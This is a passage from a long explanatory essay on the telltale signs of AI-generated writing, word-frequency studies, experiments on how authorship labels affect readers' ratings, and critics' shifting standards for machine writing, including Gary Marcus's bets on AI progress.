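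Other signs include groups of three, vague statements that a person "is associated with" something, and contrasts of the form "not only X but Y". In *Can you teach yourself to detect AI writing?*, the linguist Celeste Rodriguez Louro (2026) imitated such contrasts by writing that AI was not a fad but "an undeniable revolution". She wrote the passage herself, which also shows that a person can produce these signs at will.

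Wikipedia's WikiProject AI Cleanup lists perfect grammar and formal prose as ineffective signs of machine writing, because many editors write well. A sudden change from messages full of mistakes to flawless grammar is more suspicious. Plain wording is a weak sign of a human writer, since human editors more often write "died" than "passed away" and use qualifiers such as "perhaps".

The editors also distinguish these signs from their reasons for objecting to machine text. They warn against simply removing the telltale phrases, because the article can still break Wikipedia's policies and would be harder to find. So their guide is mainly a tool for finding suspect articles.

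### Counting the differences

Researchers can check editors' impressions by counting words, even without knowing who wrote each text. Kobak, González-Márquez and colleagues (2024), in *Delving into ChatGPT usage in academic writing through excess vocabulary*, analyzed 14.4 million abstracts of biomedical papers published since 2010. They extended each word's trend from 2021 and 2022 to predict the share of 2024 abstracts that would contain it, then compared the prediction with the actual share. "Delves" appeared in 28 times as many abstracts as expected. The share containing "potential" was 4.5 percentage points higher than expected, which suggests that language models had helped with at least 4.5% of abstracts. A set of 222 rarer words raised this minimum to 11%.

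Vocabulary had also changed suddenly during the Covid pandemic, but most of the words that became more common then were about the disease, such as "respiratory". In 2024 almost all of the words whose use rose unexpectedly were stylistic, mainly verbs and adjectives that could appear in a paper on any subject.

The 11% was a minimum because a model can edit an abstract without adding any of the words on the list. Holzwarth, González-Márquez and Kobak (2026) later made a better estimate from 1,194,287 full papers in *Most biomedical publications show signs of LLM-assisted writing*. By December 2025, 50% of abstracts contained the word "these", against the 33% they would have expected without language models. Models can only have added "these" to the 67% of abstracts that would otherwise have lacked it, so the 17-point difference means they must have helped with at least 17/67 of all abstracts,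 or 25%. Using many more words, the researchers estimated that models had helped with 68% of abstracts and 89% of full papers.

Those figures include papers that a person wrote and a model only edited. They also depend on the assumption that scientists' own vocabulary would have followed its earlier trend, although some people may now be copying the words that models overuse and others avoiding them. The counts are weak evidence about any single paper, because a third of abstracts would have contained "these" even if no one had used a model.

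Machine writing also differs from human writing in grammar. In *Do LLMs write like humans?* (2025), Alex Reinhart and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University gave six models the first 500 words of human texts and had them write the next 500. The researchers then compared 66 features of grammar, vocabulary and rhetoric. According to the summary in *Attribution Quality in AI-Generated Content* (2025), models trained to follow instructions used present participial clauses two to five times as often as people did, as in the invented sentence "The council approved the plan, signaling a new approach to housing." These models also used 1.5 to 2 times as many nouns made from verbs or adjectives, such as "implementation". GPT-4o used "camaraderie" and "palpable" more than 100 times as often as people. Using such features, a program correctly identified whether a person or a particular one of the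 six models had written a text 66% of the time, compared with 14% for random guessing.

*How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (2026) measured changes that bear on the complaint that machine writing lacks a personal voice. Compared with essays written without a model, essays that people wrote with one contained half as many pronouns and 33% more adjectives. They drew less on the writers' own experience. Even when the models were supposed to make minimal edits, they cut pronouns by 31% to 56%.

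### Current models and changing signs

Machine writing still differs from human writing in 2026, but some of the best-known signs no longer work. Gruber (2026), a technology blogger, quotes a study in which *The Economist* had ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok write versions of its articles from summaries. Its journalists compared 55,940 sentences by people and machines. Only Claude used more em dashes than the human writers, and ChatGPT used markedly fewer than any other writer. The models overused "and", wrote longer sentences and used fewer commas, semicolons and parentheses.

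Wikipedia's editors have had to keep revising their guide for the same reason. They associate "delve" mainly with text from 2023 to mid-2024, and words such as "quietly", "steady" and "practical" with text since mid-2026. The guide still treated em dashes as a current sign in October 2025, when FlowingData quoted it in *Signs of AI writing on Wikipedia* (2025). A year later the editors had moved them to a list of historical signs. They also report that the newest ChatGPT models write shorter sentences, the opposite of what *The Economist* found across four chatbots in July. The findings may differ because they cover different models and dates, but the conflict shows the risk of treating any one measurement as a general rule.

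The web as a whole lags behind the newest models. Pew Research Center's *Key words and punctuation favored by AI has spiked* analyzed 490,000 English-language web pages published since ChatGPT's release. From the first half-year average to the one dated January 2026, em dashes rose from 5.8 to 11.2 per 10,000 words, and a group of words typical of AI rose from 11.9 to 26.0. Most of the increase in these words came by early 2024, but em dashes rose mainly after mid-2024. The figures combine human and machine writing, so they cannot show how much of the increase came from people adopting the models' habits.

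People seem to be adopting some of these signs themselves. *AI is changing how we write and speak* (Axios, 2026) describes research at the Max Planck Institute for Human Development that covered 740,249 hours of recorded content and found that words such as "delve" and "meticulous" were becoming more common in speech. Such words become weaker evidence of machine writing as more people use them.

### Why these habits arise

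Language models overuse particular words even though they learn from human writing. Prediction partly explains this. Wikipedia's editors point out that a model tends to replace a rare, specific fact with something that could be true of many subjects, so an "inventor of the first train-coupling device" may become "a revolutionary titan of industry". Excluding improbable tokens also makes common words too frequent. Neither explains the overuse of "delve", which was so rare in biomedical abstracts before ChatGPT that a model simply matching their word frequencies would seldom use it.

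The likelier cause is the further training that companies give their chatbots. People compare pairs of answers, and the model is trained to produce answers more like the ones they preferred. The Reuters Institute's *How AI-generated prose diverges from human writing and why it matters* describes work by Tom Juzek and Zina Ward that links overused words to this stage. *Fully Automated Identification of Lexical Alignment and Preference-Stage Shifts* (2026) presents a method for estimating how much of a model's overuse comes from this training.

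Training of this kind can turn a slight preference into a strong habit. Suppose raters choose "underscores" over "shows" in 60 of 100 otherwise identical pairs, or odds of 1.5 to 1. In the standard mathematical account of this training, the language model's original odds of choosing "underscores" are multiplied by 1.5 raised to a power, which is higher when developers let the model move further from its starting point. If the power is 10, the odds are multiplied by about 58, and the model uses a word about 37 times in 100 where it once used it 1 time in 100. Each rater saw only one pair at a time, so none of them chose how often the word would appear.

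It is less certain why raters would favor "delve" in particular. One theory is that companies employed raters in African countries where the word is more common in English. The journalist Alex Hern has supported this theory, and McGill University has published an account of it. The theory might explain some vocabulary, but it does not obviously explain em dashes.

These habits become easier to see across many articles. If one person in 1,000 would call a town "a testament to resilience", someone who reads 200 articles about towns, each by a different person, will probably never see the phrase. If a model uses it in one article in 20, the same reader will see it about ten times. It is very unlikely that 200 different people would have written that set, even though a person could have written any one of the articles. *Literary Non-Style in LLM-Generated Text* (2026) found that models also varied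 their phrases less than people did. The models used "one of the most" 2,787 times, compared with 870 times in the human collection.

Each model has its own habits. *How Well Can Large Language Models Impersonate Individual Authors?* (2026) plotted reviews by six models according to style, and each model's reviews formed a separate cluster. A reader who has learned ChatGPT's habits may therefore miss those of another model.

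### Wrongful suspicion

Models learned many of these habits from people. In *The Em Dash*, 99% Invisible reports that a Reddit user suspected Bryan Vance of using AI because he had used an em dash. Vance likes the mark. Brando Miranda (2026), in *The Em Dash Is Only an AI Fingerprint*, writes that people told him for a year that his writing sounded like AI for the same reason. He had learned to use dashes from William Zinsser's *On Writing Well*, a guide to nonfiction first published in 1976. Both cases rest on the writers' own accounts, but em dashes alone were poor evidence against them. Miranda argues that readers should compare a text with the same person's earlier writing.

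Even skilled readers will make false accusations. In its *WikiProject AI Cleanup/Guide*, the Wikipedia group warns editors not to trust their own impressions too much, since research suggests that even heavy users of language models are right only about 90% of the time. The share of accusations that are false also depends on how common machine text is. The practised readers in Russell and colleagues' experiment caught 93% of machine articles and wrongly flagged about 4% of human ones. If machines had written 100 of 1,000 articles, readers with those rates would correctly flag 93 and wrongly flag 36, so more than a quarter of their accusations would be false. Wikipedia allows editors to quickly delete a page as machine-written only if it shows the most objective signs, and its editors warn that false accusations can drive newcomers away.

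Some writers reportedly now avoid words that readers associate with machines. Mezeklieva (2026) investigates this reaction in *Machine Speech, Human Speech*. These writers may be protecting themselves from suspicion while thinking no less of the words.

### A higher bar or a sharper eye

Readers may no longer be satisfied with correct, fluent prose and may now want variety, a personal voice and some sign of effort. The popular complaint that machine text is "slop", meaning careless and mass-produced, fits this explanation. Boing Boing was using the word "sloptext" by July 2024, in *A new generation of AI text tells to watch out for*, and Literary Hub's *Here's a handy guide to help you spot AI writing* complained of "a flood of slop" that could ruin the internet. Alternatively, readers may have learned to see a real difference that earlier readers missed.

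The word counts and grammatical measurements support the second explanation, because the differences exist whether or not anyone dislikes them. But earlier readers mostly did not overlook these signs, since much of what readers notice now is new in later models. The original GPT-3 had no training on human ratings, and few people had access to it, so nobody in 2020 could have grown tired of its favorite phrases. Untrained readers of early machine text mainly missed nonsense and repetition. A further test would be to show GPT-3's 2020 articles to today's practised readers. If they did well, earlier readers had missed something visible, but if they did no better than guessing, their skill would be limited to the habits of later models.

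Readers also wanted a personal voice in earlier research. In Jakesch and colleagues' study, about a quarter of participants' explanations concerned tone, and participants already associated warm language with people and impersonal, monotonous language with machines. The demand for variety across thousands of texts seems new, but people had little reason to make it before one program was writing for millions.

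The word "slop" is the best evidence that the bar has risen, although people who use it are often judging the care behind a text rather than whether it seems human. They may accept that a person could have written every sentence of an article, and object that nobody took the trouble to. This demand for care adds to earlier demands, but not everyone makes it. By the end of 2025, about nine in ten biomedical papers showed signs of a model's help, so many scientists evidently found such wording good enough to publish under their own names.

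## Experiments on authorship labels and on what people call human

The complaint that machine text is slop shows what some readers demand now, but not what they demanded before. Experiments can better test whether the standard moves, because researchers can change one thing people know and see how their judgments change. Some researchers have told people about advances in AI and then asked what is essential to being human. Others have given readers a text and told them that either a person or a machine wrote it. The difference in ratings between the two labels is called the label effect.

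### What people call essential after reading about AI

Erik Santoro and Benoît Monin, then both at Stanford University, became interested in the subject when the program AlphaGo was beating the world's best Go players. Simmons (2023) reports in *In an Age of Ubiquitous AI* that people who discussed its victories often seemed defensive and turned to what AI could not yet do. Santoro and Monin wondered whether people who felt less special would change their criteria for being human. In 2023 they published five studies with 5,111 participants and named their finding the "AI effect". That name was already used for the historical pattern in which a task stops counting as a sign of intelligence once machines can do it, so "Santoro and Monin's effect" is clearer.

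The researchers began with a list of 20 human attributes. Ten were things AI could also do to some degree, including using language, using logic, communicating, remembering things and recognizing faces. The other ten seemed distinctive to humans, including having a personality, holding beliefs, being moral, having a sense of humor and feeling love. About 200 people rated how capable humans and AI were of each. They rated humans higher on all 20, by a little on the shared attributes and by a lot on the distinctive ones.

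In the main experiment, about 400 people read an article called "The Artificial Intelligence Revolution" and about 400 read one on the remarkable attributes of trees. Everyone then rated how essential each of the 20 attributes was to being human. Those who had read about AI gave the distinctive attributes higher ratings. Further experiments tested other explanations, such as participants giving the answer they thought the researchers wanted. In one, the researchers just mentioned that AI was improving instead of using an article. Monin said the result was the same every time.

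Santoro and Monin had also expected people to downgrade the shared attributes, but they confirm in their account for the Society for Personality and Social Psychology (SPSP) that this did not happen. The shared attributes included "using language", which people who moved the goalposts in response to machine writing would be expected to downgrade. Participants instead gave more weight to attributes they thought machines lacked, much as a critic might accept that one condition has been met and then ask for something harder.

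The ratings of the shared attributes did fall relative to the others. Suppose someone rates logic and love at 5 out of 7, reads about AI, and then rates logic 5 and love 6. They consider logic as essential as before, but now less essential than love. If they think of being human as a checklist, logic is still on it, but if they weigh the attributes against each other, a machine that is good at logic now gets less credit than before.

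It is also possible that nobody's standard changed. Someone who has just read about motorcycles and is asked what is essential to a bicycle will probably mention the pedals, because motorcycles are similar but have none. An article about AI makes love and morality stand out for the same reason. An article about trees does not, since trees lack logic and language as well as love. Participants may therefore have answered a slightly different question, about what separates humans from the thing they had just read about.

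Santoro and Monin collected their data in the months before ChatGPT became widely known. Monin thinks the effect is probably growing, because people now hear about AI constantly. The experiments cannot confirm this, since participants gave their ratings soon after reading, and the results don't show whether the shift lasted even an hour. Santoro and Monin also ask whether people who use AI tools every day might stop feeling threatened.

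Repeating the studies now would be a stronger test, because the originals could only show which attributes people emphasize while machines still seem to lack them. The list of distinctively human attributes includes humor and personality, which many people may now think AI can imitate or even possess. If people came to see those two as less important to being human as they credited machines with them, but did not do the same for love and morality, that would be good evidence of a retreating standard.

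None of these ratings is about writing. Someone can believe relationships are essential to being human and also think GPT-3's news articles read exactly like a journalist's.

### After seeing what ChatGPT can do

A later study by Oliver Jacobs, Farid Pazhoohi and Alan Kingstone found partly the opposite. The developmental psychologist who writes as pilyoung summarizes it in *Large Language Models Have Divergent Effects on Self-Perceptions of Mind*. The 133 participants, whose average age was 40, rated their own minds' capacity to act and to feel before and after reading scenarios in which ChatGPT answered difficult questions. After reading them, participants rated their own minds higher but the human mind as less unique.

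Jacobs and colleagues suggest that people protect themselves by playing down ChatGPT's abilities when they compare it with themselves, but become less sure when they compare it with humanity in general. The higher self-ratings do look defensive. The lower ratings for uniqueness are a concession, which participants extended to the capacity to feel, even though answering hard questions is not evidence of feeling.

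This does not contradict Santoro and Monin, because an attribute can be essential without being unique. A heart is essential to a human, but a dog has one too. Someone who has just seen ChatGPT at work could decide that feelings matter more to being human than they had thought, and become less certain that only humans have them.

Jacobs and colleagues measured the same people twice, an advantage over Santoro and Monin, who compared different groups. But people may answer differently the second time simply because they have already thought about the question, and the study had only 133 participants. It is better evidence that people do not always respond to AI by insisting on human uniqueness than of how large either change was.

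### Stories with true and false labels

Sydney Sears and Deena Skolnick Weisberg of Villanova University tested authorship labels on fiction in *Bot or not*, which the journal *Judgment and Decision Making* published in the summer of 2026. They used six short stories, three by human authors and three by ChatGPT on similar themes. Each of 1,682 adults read one story, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *AI-Generated Stories Beat Human-Written Ones on Quality Ratings, Study Finds*. The researchers told half of the readers that a human had written their story and the other half that ChatGPT had, regardless of who actually wrote it.

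Readers rated ChatGPT's stories 6% higher for quality and 8% higher for engagement, Il Foglio reports in *If the stories written by AI are more in line* (2026). Believing that a human wrote a story raised ratings by about 3%. Readers gave their highest ratings to ChatGPT's stories when they thought a person had written them, according to a statement by the publisher quoted in The Star's *People cannot tell whether short stories are generated by AI* (2026).

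These figures allow a rough comparison if we assume that the two effects add up. If a human story with an AI label is rated 100 for quality, the same story would score about 103 with a human label. A ChatGPT story would score about 106 with an AI label and 109 with a human label. ChatGPT's stories would therefore still score higher if every label were true. The human label raised ratings, but by less than the difference between the two sets of stories.

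The label effect is still the more trustworthy of the two findings. Each story appeared with both labels, so story quality cannot explain the difference. The comparison between human and machine writing depends on three stories of each kind, and three better human stories might have reversed it.

In two further experiments, a total of 905 people read a human story and a ChatGPT story on the same theme and said which was which. They were right about 39% of the time in one experiment and 52% in the other. If about 450 people took part in each, 39% is too far below half to be chance, so a real difference between the stories misled those readers. With so few stories, though, a single misleading pair could have strongly influenced the result. People who reported more expertise with AI did better, as practised readers did in other experiments. Those who reported more literary expertise did no better,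 as Holloway notes in *News Summary*, written for an association of self-publishing authors.

Weisberg's explanation is that people underestimate what AI can do because they think creative writing requires emotional understanding and lived experience. A reader who believes this and enjoys a story will conclude that a person wrote it. Cameron Jones, who had run the Turing test experiments with Bergen, suggested that readers might enjoy the machine's stories more because models learn to be a sort of average, inoffensive individual who can appeal to almost anyone.

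Il Foglio, an Italian newspaper, drew a harsher conclusion from the label effect, calling the idea that a story is worth more because of the life and work behind it an "aesthetic prejudice". The newspaper may be right, but lower ratings for stories with an AI label do not establish this, because readers can have several reasons for rating them lower.

### What a lower rating can mean

When the same text gets a lower rating under an AI label, the difference must come from the reader. Readers may hold machines to a stricter standard, so that a cliché they would forgive in a person counts heavily against a program. Or they may judge the words by the same standard but also value human authorship for itself, as a collector pays more for an original painting than for a perfect copy. Only the first explanation involves a different view of what good or human-like writing is.

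A stricter standard for machines and a preference for human authorship can lower ratings in different ways. Suppose a reader who thinks a person wrote a story gives it 80 points, minus 5 for each cliché. If the story has an AI label, a stricter standard might raise the deduction to 8 points per cliché. A preference for human authorship might instead take 8 points off every story with that label, however well written it is.

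| What the reader believes | No clichés | Four clichés |
|---|---|---|
| A person wrote it | 80 | 60 |
| A machine wrote it, and the reader is stricter with machines | 80 | 48 |
| A machine wrote it, and the reader values human authorship | 72 | 52 |

Researchers could distinguish a stricter standard from a preference for human authorship by preparing several versions of one story with different numbers of faults and showing each version under both labels. A stricter standard would widen the gap between the labels as the story got worse, while a preference for human authorship would leave the gap unchanged. The Villanova experiment used one version of each story, so its 3% result is compatible with either explanation or a mixture of the two.

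Expectations complicate this test because they can change how a reader interprets a text. A reader who expects nonsense from a machine may take an obscure metaphor for a mistake, but would have looked for a meaning in it if a poet's name were attached. The ratings would then look like those of a stricter judge, even though the reader's standard was the same. Asking participants to mark each fault they noticed would show whether they found more faults or penalized the same faults more heavily.

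Researchers can also ask people to rate a text, then tell them who wrote it and ask them to rate it again. If the ratings fall even though nobody has reread the text, the drop is unlikely to come from newly noticed faults.

### Where the penalty comes from

The largest set of label experiments supports the authorship explanation somewhat better than the stricter standard, though not decisively. PsyPost's *People consistently devalue creative writing generated by artificial intelligence* describes sixteen experiments with 27,491 participants. University of Michigan researcher Berg and colleagues gave people poems and stories by ChatGPT, telling some that ChatGPT was the author and others that a human was. Readers judged the same writing less authentic and less enjoyable when they thought AI was involved, according to the University of Michigan's *Readers Less Favorable Toward AI-Generated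 Creative Writing, Berg Research Finds* (2026).

The penalty was persistent but so small that single experiments did not always detect it on every measure. In one with 2,755 participants, the AI label reduced enjoyment but had no clear effect on ratings of creativity or quality. In another, with 3,510 participants, it reduced enjoyment and ratings of creativity but not ratings of quality. The first experiment, in March 2023, credited the human-labelled poems to "a poet", whereas many later ones credited the text to a participant in an earlier study. Poets have a reputation for writing well, which could explain part of the difference in the first experiment.

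The researchers also looked for conditions under which the penalty would disappear. They asked some of 3,590 readers to consider a story's artistry and others to consider its objective quality and coherence. If people object to machines only as artists, the readers considering coherence should have minded the AI label less, but they minded it about as much. The test was imperfect because both groups then rated how appealing the story was, and a reader can find a coherent story unappealing for other reasons.

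Participants also rated each text's effort, authenticity and emotion, and the AI label lowered all three ratings. When the researchers adjusted statistically for perceived effort, the penalty vanished, and in one experiment the AI label even became an advantage. Effort concerns how someone made a text rather than its words, so this suggests that participants valued authorship. But they judged effort and quality in the same sitting. Someone who disliked a story because of its label may have marked it down on every question, in which case the low effort score would be a result of the dislike rather than its cause.

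Another of these experiments comes close to testing whether news of AI progress raises the standard people apply to machine writing. Before rating a story, some of its 1,526 participants read about AI's impressive emotional capabilities, some about its cognitive capabilities and some about quantum computing. Others rated the story before reading any article. The AI label lowered ratings overall, but the researchers found no sign that its effect depended on what people had read, even though Santoro and Monin had found that a similar article changed what people called essential to being human. The experiment could have missed a modest change, because detecting a difference between two small penalties takes far more participants than detecting one of them.

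ChatGPT had written every text in these experiments, so they could not show whether readers would also mark down a person's work if they thought a machine had written it. The University of Florida's *People Hate Stories They Think Were Written by AI* (2024) reports that Haoran Chu, a professor of public relations, and a co-author found that readers rated stories poorly when told that AI had written them, whoever the author was. The Villanova study found the same pattern two years later.

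Genre may matter too. Messingschlager and Appel (2022) found that an AI label made readers less absorbed in contemporary fiction. Their second experiment, with 489 participants, found the same effect for contemporary stories but not for science fiction. A general objection to machine authors should apply to both genres, so the difference suggests that readers doubt a machine's ability to write about ordinary human life. Berg and colleagues initially found a smaller penalty for stories about aliens than for stories about people, but this result did not replicate with new stories, so the role of genre remains uncertain.

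Telling readers who wrote a text can lower their opinion of machine writing or raise their opinion of human writing. Most label experiments cannot separate these effects, because every reader gets one label or the other. *Empathy Toward Artificial Intelligence Versus Human Experiences and the Role of Transparency* reports ratings from readers who were told the author and from readers who were not. Participants rated their empathy with stories chosen or written to match their own experiences. Disclosure mainly affected ChatGPT's stories, lowering average empathy for them by 0.22 points in one comparison and 0.28 in another. Empathy for human stories barely changed, rising by 0.09 points in the first comparison and falling by 0.03 in the second.

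That loss could be enough to change the outcome. When participants weren't told who the author was, stories that ChatGPT based on the participant's own story scored 4.30, against 3.96 for human stories. With disclosure, the scores were 4.02 and 3.93, and the difference was no longer statistically significant. Participants saw different stories depending on what they had written themselves, so this comparison is less exact than one that changes only the label.

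### What readers say and what they do

In most label experiments, readers lose nothing by judging a text harshly. Abel and Johnson (2025), in *AI Bias for Creative Writing*, instead asked how much readers would pay or work to finish a story. They had GPT-4 write the story in the style of the author Jason Brown, told 654 participants either that a human wrote it or that AI did, and stopped it before the end.

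Participants who thought AI had written the story rated it significantly lower. But they spent as long reading it as the others did, and were willing to pay and work as much to finish it. This was true even of the 36% who said they valued human writing more than AI writing. Similarly, when Berg and colleagues offered 864 people another piece of writing if they gave up a ten-cent bonus, the label made no significant difference to how many accepted.

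The results fit the idea that an AI label changes people's stated opinions of a text more than their interest in it. A reader may think human work should be ranked higher and still want to know how an AI-labeled story ends. But a test based on a few cents and an unfinished story is limited evidence. People often finish books they consider bad, so wanting to know the ending doesn't mean they think the writing is as good as a person's.

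### Judgments without labels

When readers don't know who wrote a text, human authorship can affect how they value it only through their guesses. In 2024 the philosophers Brian Porter and Edouard Machery compared poems by ten well-known poets, from Chaucer to the contemporary writer Dorothea Lasky, with poems ChatGPT 3.5 had written in the same styles. They used the first poems the model produced rather than picking the best. The 1,634 participants, most of whom seldom read poetry, scored slightly below chance at telling the two apart, because they took ChatGPT's poems for human more often than the real poets' work.

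Porter and Machery then had another 696 people rate the poems for qualities such as rhythm and beauty. These readers preferred ChatGPT's poems overall, but gave lower ratings for quality when told that the poems were by AI than when told they were by a human. Porter and Machery think ChatGPT's poems did well because they were simpler, and that readers mistook the difficulty of the human poems for a program's incoherence. Many participants therefore seem to have expected a human poem to make sense and be pleasant to read, a standard that ChatGPT met better than Chaucer or T. S. Eliot did. This standard was a poor guide to authorship, but nothing suggests that participants gave it up after the machine had met it. Those who were told that a poem was by AI marked it down because of this new information about its author.

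Expert readers can be much harder to please, even without labels. In 2025 Tuhin Chakrabarty and colleagues had chatbots and writers with graduate training in creative writing imitate 50 award-winning authors. Then 159 expert and ordinary readers compared pairs of excerpts without knowing who had written them. When the chatbots worked from instructions and examples, experts strongly preferred the human writers for style and quality, while ordinary readers' preferences were mixed.

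After the researchers gave ChatGPT further training on each author's complete works, at a median cost of $81 per author, experts now preferred the machine's excerpts, by a wide margin for faithfulness to the author's style and by a smaller one for quality. The extra training had removed many features typical of the model's writing, including its clichés.

The experts could have rejected the machine's excerpts out of prejudice only if they recognized them. They could probably recognize excerpts from the ordinary chatbots, whose habits practised readers know, so prejudice might have affected their first verdict. Their second verdict shows that they would prefer a machine's writing when it met their standard. The gap between experts and ordinary readers is also an actual example of a difference between people that could be mistaken for a rising standard in published opinion.

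### A double standard and a moving one

Readers show a label effect when they judge the same text differently depending on who they think wrote it. This is a double standard, but not necessarily a moving one, because a moving standard changes over time. A reader who always takes three points off machine writing applies the same double standard every year. A standard can also move without a label effect, if a reader expects more of all writing each year.

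A series of label experiments could reveal a moving standard if the penalty for a machine label grew as models improved, but the existing studies do not form such a series. Köbis and Mossink found that judges slightly preferred human poems to GPT-2's, whether or not they knew which were which. Messingschlager and Appel found a label effect in 2022, the year of ChatGPT's release, and later studies have mostly found one too. However, Köbis and Mossink's judges chose between two poems, while later participants usually rated one text, and the studies also used different texts, labels and participants. These differences make it unclear whether people began to mind machine authorship only after machines became good at writing.

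The sixteen experiments reported by PsyPost began in March 2023 and continued as newer models appeared, but the researchers kept changing the texts and questions to explore different causes. The Villanova study covered only one point in time. A fair comparison would show the same texts, with the same labels and questions, to similar groups of people every few years. If readers in 2020 called a GPT-3 story human-like and readers in 2026 who did not know its author disagreed, the standard for the writing itself would have risen. People would have come to care more about who wrote it if the only change was a wider gap between ratings under the different labels.

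Even that would describe only groups. To find out whether individuals change their standard once a machine meets it, researchers would have to ask people in advance what a text must do to count as human-like, show them an unlabeled machine text that does it, and record their verdict. They would then reveal the author and ask whether the original criterion had been good enough. Some people would probably stand by it, and others would say they had assumed the author was human. None of these experiments asked participants to state a criterion in advance.

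## Critics, forecasters and bettors followed over time

Some critics and forecasters wrote down what machines could not do, or what it would take to persuade them, and later commented on machines that did it. Their records can be used to test directly the charge of moving the goalposts, which people usually make against a group. Scientific American's *Each Time AI Gets Smarter, We Change the Definition of Intelligence*, from November 2025, makes the charge against everyone, saying that whenever AI reaches the bar for a human skill, "we raise it". Its author, Deni Ellis Béchard, reports a friend's view that most people in 1995 would have considered today's systems humanlike, but he does not name anyone who set a criterion in 1995 and later withdrew it.

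A forecaster commits only to a date, and a theorist only to an account of what an ability requires. Neither sets a criterion for human-like writing, so either can be badly wrong about machine writing without having changed their standard.

### Gary Marcus and the grammar of GPT-2

Gary Marcus began as a psychologist of language, working with Steven Pinker at MIT on the mistakes children make with English verbs. A child who says "eated" has applied the general past-tense rule to an irregular verb. The neural networks of the time tended to make less human mistakes, such as the blend "ated".

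In *The Algebraic Mind* (2001), Marcus reviewed 21 neural networks built to model the English past tense. He concluded that the successful ones contained machinery for operations over variables. The rule "add -ed to any regular verb" is such an operation, because it works on whatever regular verb it is given, including one the speaker has just invented. Marcus objected only to one simple kind of network, and he complained that audiences took him for an opponent of all of them. He also pointed out that some networks implemented rules without their designers intending it.

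By September 2019 he sounded more hostile. He wrote that deep learning, which uses neural networks with many layers, had no direct way of handling compositionality, the way a sentence's meaning depends on its parts and their arrangement. GPT-2 was one of his targets.

The pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist, who had read Marcus's book as a teenager and gone on to work in AI, thought this conflicted with the book. GPT-2 almost always wrote grammatical sentences, with correct verb agreement, irregular forms and nested clauses. In 2001 Marcus had argued that grammar of this kind needs structured representations, whether a network contains them explicitly or in hidden form. So either GPT-2 had such representations, or a program could write fluently without them. Nostalgebraist thought either answer would be an important discovery about language, and accused Marcus and Pinker of ignoring it to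 argue about whether GPT-2 was the right path to AI.

Nostalgebraist admitted that GPT-2 was weaker on the tests psychologists give children. In the best-known test, a child sees an invented creature called a wug and has to give the plural. GPT-2's results on this were equivocal, even though it could write long, elegant sentences.

One reader replied that Marcus had been talking about meaning, which GPT-2's kind of writing mostly did not require. The reader quoted a sentence GPT-2 had generated, which said that a dog has as many legs as a man but fewer than a gorilla. Nostalgebraist accepted that linguists usually define compositionality in terms of meaning. But a program given only words cannot connect them with things, whatever its design, so on this reading Marcus's complaint would apply to every text-only model. It would not apply to deep learning in general, since some neural networks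 write captions for pictures. Marcus had also described the fault as a lack of structure, and his book had treated grammar and knowledge as equally dependent on it.

Nostalgebraist gives a good answer to the claim that deep learning cannot represent structure. To make a verb agree with a subject twenty words earlier, a program has to keep track of which noun is the subject, and GPT-2 usually got this right. But its grammar is not evidence that it had learned facts such as how many legs a dog has, which Marcus also cared about.

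About a year later, nostalgebraist had doubts about the essay. It had exaggerated how far events had followed Marcus's advice, since he had wanted designers to build knowledge of language into their networks, and the transformer was not designed to encode particular rules of grammar. Nostalgebraist also no longer thought the transformer was specially suited to language. OpenAI's research in 2020 suggested that older designs might do as well with enough data and computing power, and that the transformer also worked for images and mathematics. Nostalgebraist still believed that GPT-2 was neglected evidence about language, but had come to think Marcus would hold to his view "in the face of arbitrary feats of competence".

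In that last remark, nostalgebraist suspected that no performance would satisfy Marcus, which is a different accusation from moving the goalposts. Marcus did not promise in 2001 to call a program human-like, or intelligent, once its grammar was good. He had a theory of what good grammar requires, and GPT-2 was a chance to test it. It is fair to ask whether he should have done more with that chance.

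Some people with similar training did treat such programs as a refutation of their earlier beliefs. Corey Washington, a linguist at MIT in the mid-1980s who later turned to neuroscience, said that before seeing GPT-2's results he would have given its method no chance of working. The linguists he knew as a student had called machine translation lunacy, and he described the later success of machine translation as a "complete falsification" of their outlook. His earlier opinion is known only from his own recollection, so it is weaker evidence than a published one.

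### Marcus's lists

In a January 2020 essay on GPT-2 and the nature of intelligence, Marcus granted that the model was fluent and gave it simple problems to complete. When he wrote that six frogs were on a log, two left and three joined, it gave the total as seventeen. Later models solved most of the problems he published. Scott Alexander's *Somewhat Contra Marcus On AI Scaling* quotes Marcus as agreeing that GPT-3 was "genuinely better than GPT-2" and that the chance of a correct answer had risen for any given example. He saw no reason to think the underlying problem had gone away.

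Marcus had used GPT-2's failure on an arithmetic problem about frogs as evidence that it understood the world poorly, so one correct answer would not refute him. But if he responds to every solved problem with a new one, nobody can tell how many solved problems would be enough to refute him. A list of problems fixed in advance avoids this, and Marcus published one in 2022.

Elon Musk predicted that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning a machine with roughly the full range of human mental abilities, would arrive by 2029. Gary Marcus then offered to bet $100,000 that by that year AI would manage fewer than three of these five tasks: following a film, understanding a novel, cooking in an unfamiliar kitchen, writing a bug-free program of more than 10,000 lines, and turning published mathematical proofs into a form that a computer can check. Marcus and Wadhwa (2022) report that Vivek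 Wadhwa matched his stake and other experts raised the pool to $500,000. Musk did not respond.

On 30 December 2024, Marcus agreed to a bet with Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who had left OpenAI that October. The terms they published list ten tasks at three levels of difficulty.

| Level | Tasks |
|---|---|
| Ordinary adults | Follow a new film and explain its plot and characters; do the same for a new novel; write short biographies and obituaries without invented facts; learn a new video game within hours and solve its puzzles |
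| Experts | Write persuasive legal briefs without invented cases; write a bug-free program of more than 10,000 lines from a plain description |
| The most able people | Write Pulitzer-caliber books; write Oscar-caliber screenplays; make Nobel-caliber discoveries; convert published proofs into a form a computer can check |

If AI can do at least eight of these tasks by the end of 2027, Marcus gives $2,000 to a charity Brundage chooses. Otherwise Brundage gives $20,000 to a charity Marcus chooses. A panel of judges acceptable to both men will decide. A task counts if AI could do it with modest resources, such as a million dollars of computing and ten weeks of one person's work, even if nobody has tried. The bettors allow some tailoring to each task but not ten completely separate systems.

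The odds show that Brundage was confident, since on average he gains only if the chance of success is above 20,000/22,000, or 91%. They are weak evidence of what Marcus believed, because he could expect to profit even if he thought success was 85% likely. The terms include a note against inferring his beliefs from them.

Four of the five tasks from 2022 reappear on the 2024 list, so Marcus largely kept his criteria through the arrival of ChatGPT and GPT-4. The bettors left out the fifth task, cooking, because they did not want the result to depend on progress in robotics. The pass mark became harder to reach, however. In 2022 a machine could have won with the film, the novel and the program. Only six of the ten tasks on the new list are below the highest level, so a machine that does eight must do at least two from that level, including a prizeworthy book, screenplay or discovery.

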